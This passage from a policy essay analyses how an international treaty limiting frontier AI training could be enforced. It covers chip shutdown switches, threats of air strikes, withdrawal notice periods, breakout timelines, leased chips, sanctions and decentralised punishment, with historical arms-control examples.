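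In republican terms this is the most interesting of the sabotage proposals, because it gives weaker states a share in the power to stop others instead of relying on the common body. But the United States and China would have to put their most valuable industry in places that their rivals can easily destroy. A low threshold for shutdown also lets a bloc blackmail other members by threatening to use the switch, particularly once hospitals and banks depend on the sites. The switches would not reach a member's undeclared chips, and that member would gain enormously if everyone else's chips were shut down. The proposal also works only once the great powers have handed over their computing, which is the hardest part.

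The last instrument is open war. Katzke and Futerman quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. They doubt that a treaty has to rest on such threats once leaders understand the danger, but they agree that a project to build superintelligence could provoke an attack. They reason that a state can race without much risk of war only if its rivals do not see what is at stake, do not know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves.

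Past attacks have had mixed results. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which inspectors had been visiting, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The attack helped drive Iraq's work into a secret weapons programme, which had far more money and people and which inspectors failed to find until 1991. Against a nuclear power, an air strike would also risk the catastrophe that most people would want an AI union to prevent. Like every other instrument, the threat of attack is credible against a small state but hardly credible against a great power.

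### Leaving lawfully

A member that wants to build a forbidden model can withdraw instead of cheating. Chayes and Chayes note that every American-Soviet arms control agreement let a party withdraw at short notice if "extraordinary events" had put its "supreme interests" at risk. The party judges for itself whether this has happened. North Korea relied on the same kind of clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

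The usual notice period in such treaties is three or six months, but even two years may not be enough. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons, required two years' notice. When Japan gave notice in December 1934, its designers had already started on the *Yamato*, which would be nearly twice that size. Japan laid the ship's keel less than a year after it left the treaty. The notice period delayed construction but didn't stop Japan from preparing for it. An AI developer could likewise spend its notice period writing code, gathering data and testing methods on small permitted models, so that it could start the forbidden training run as soon as the period ended.

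The danger of an exit depends on the notice period, the breakout time and the time others need to respond. If the leaving member observes the limits until its notice expires, the others have the notice period plus the breakout time to respond. With three months' notice and chips that need 12 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, they have about 102 days from the announcement. If inspectors had also stored the fast cables in another country, and refitting them took two months, the others would have about 162 days. In either case, if their council needed 30 days to decide, members with similar chips would still have time to prepare to match the run.

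A member that secretly starts a prohibited training run is more dangerous than one that starts openly, whether or not it gives notice of withdrawal. If inspectors discover the run after 14 days, the council takes 30 days to release the other members from their limits, and those members then need as long as the violator to complete the same run, the violator will finish 44 days before them.

| | Chips only switched off | Fast cables also stored abroad |
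|---|---|---|
| Time the violator needs | 12 days | 72 days |
| Time left to stop it after discovery | None | 58 days |
| Violator's head start if the council takes 30 days | 44 days | 44 days |
| Violator's head start if the limits lapse at once | 14 days | 14 days |

Storing the cables abroad gives rivals almost two months to talk, threaten or act before the violator's model exists. It does not shorten the violator's head start, because the rivals have to refit their own cables too. The head start depends on how quickly inspectors notice the violation and the council decides, and an automatic rule would cut it from 44 days to 14.

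Matching the violator restores the balance between rivals, but it leaves the world with two forbidden models instead of one. That is acceptable if the main fear is that one country will dominate the rest. If the main fear is that people will lose control of the system, a second run makes things worse, and the other countries would want to use the 58 days to stop the first run.

Members could ask for a longer notice period, such as two years, to give diplomats time to find out what the departing member wants and perhaps offer it. But this would make governments more reluctant to join, and a government that believed its rival was already cheating would break the treaty rather than wait. The longer notice period would then have made its exit unlawful without delaying it. A notice period protects the other members only if inspectors stay until the last day, so the treaty should treat removing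 them as an immediate breach.

**Returning the chips** would address the problem more directly. American law requires civilian nuclear export agreements to let the United States demand its material and equipment back if the buyer sets off a nuclear explosion or ends international inspection. An AI union could lease chips to members on similar terms, but someone would have to collect them from a country that refused to return them. Collection would be unnecessary if the chips stopped working unless several members renewed their licence, provided the departing member's engineers could not remove the lock. Middle-sized states that import all their chips might accept such a lease. The return requirement would not apply to the United States, and it would constrain China less as China makes more of its own chips.

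Automatic sanctions would save governments from bargaining over each response. They would also protect small members, who could tell an angry great power that the treaty had left them no choice. But an automatic rule only removes the need for a vote, and each country still has to stop the shipments itself. When UN sanctions were restored under the Iran agreement, for example, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

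A penalty for leaving also conflicts with a right to leave, and a ruinous one would make that right worthless as a protection against the common body. The union could reasonably follow the logic of outcasting, so that a state that leaves loses the benefits of membership, such as shared models and leased chips. It would remain answerable for breaches it committed before leaving, as it would under the general law of treaties. The other members would add new punishments only if it then did something they would treat as a threat from any country.

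A strong member can also use the right to leave as a bargaining tool. In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail, because it thought the rates favoured Chinese sellers. The following September the other members agreed to let it set its own rates for incoming parcels from 2020, and it stayed. Hathaway and Shapiro use the postal union as an example of a body that enforces its rules by exclusion, but in this case a member got the rules changed by threatening to leave. In an AI union, the United States or China could make the same threat to get a higher limit, and the others might prefer a looser treaty to losing one of the two most important members.

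### Whether it would still be weak

The earlier condition shows how much power the union would need. Suppose inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheats and undetected cheating is worth 100. If half of all discoveries lead to punishment, the violator's loss must exceed 22 to deter cheating. If only one in ten does, the loss must exceed 111, which is more than undetected cheating is worth. Little short of war or the loss of most of their foreign trade could hurt the United States or China that much. Punishments that hurt a great power more are also less likely to be carried out, because they do more harm to those who impose them.

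If the common body could inflict such a loss by itself, it would no longer be the weak body that members had agreed to. Craig expected a nuclear union to become this powerful. An army is the most obvious way to gain such power, but a switch that could turn off most of the world's frontier chips, or sole control over their supply, would have much the same effect. A council that held the switch could dictate terms on matters far beyond AI, and members would have to trust it not to do so.

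The union can stay weak if its members do the punishing. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement is often decentralised and does not need every signatory to take part. The common body would then establish what had happened, say how large a response was lawful, and release the others from their limits without delay. In Deudney's terms that is still a negarchy, but it depends mostly on the relationship between the United States and China. If either broke the limit, the other would have to lead the response. If they broke it together, or agreed to overlook each other's breaches, the remaining members could refuse to trade and could publish the inspectors' findings, but they could not make either one stop.
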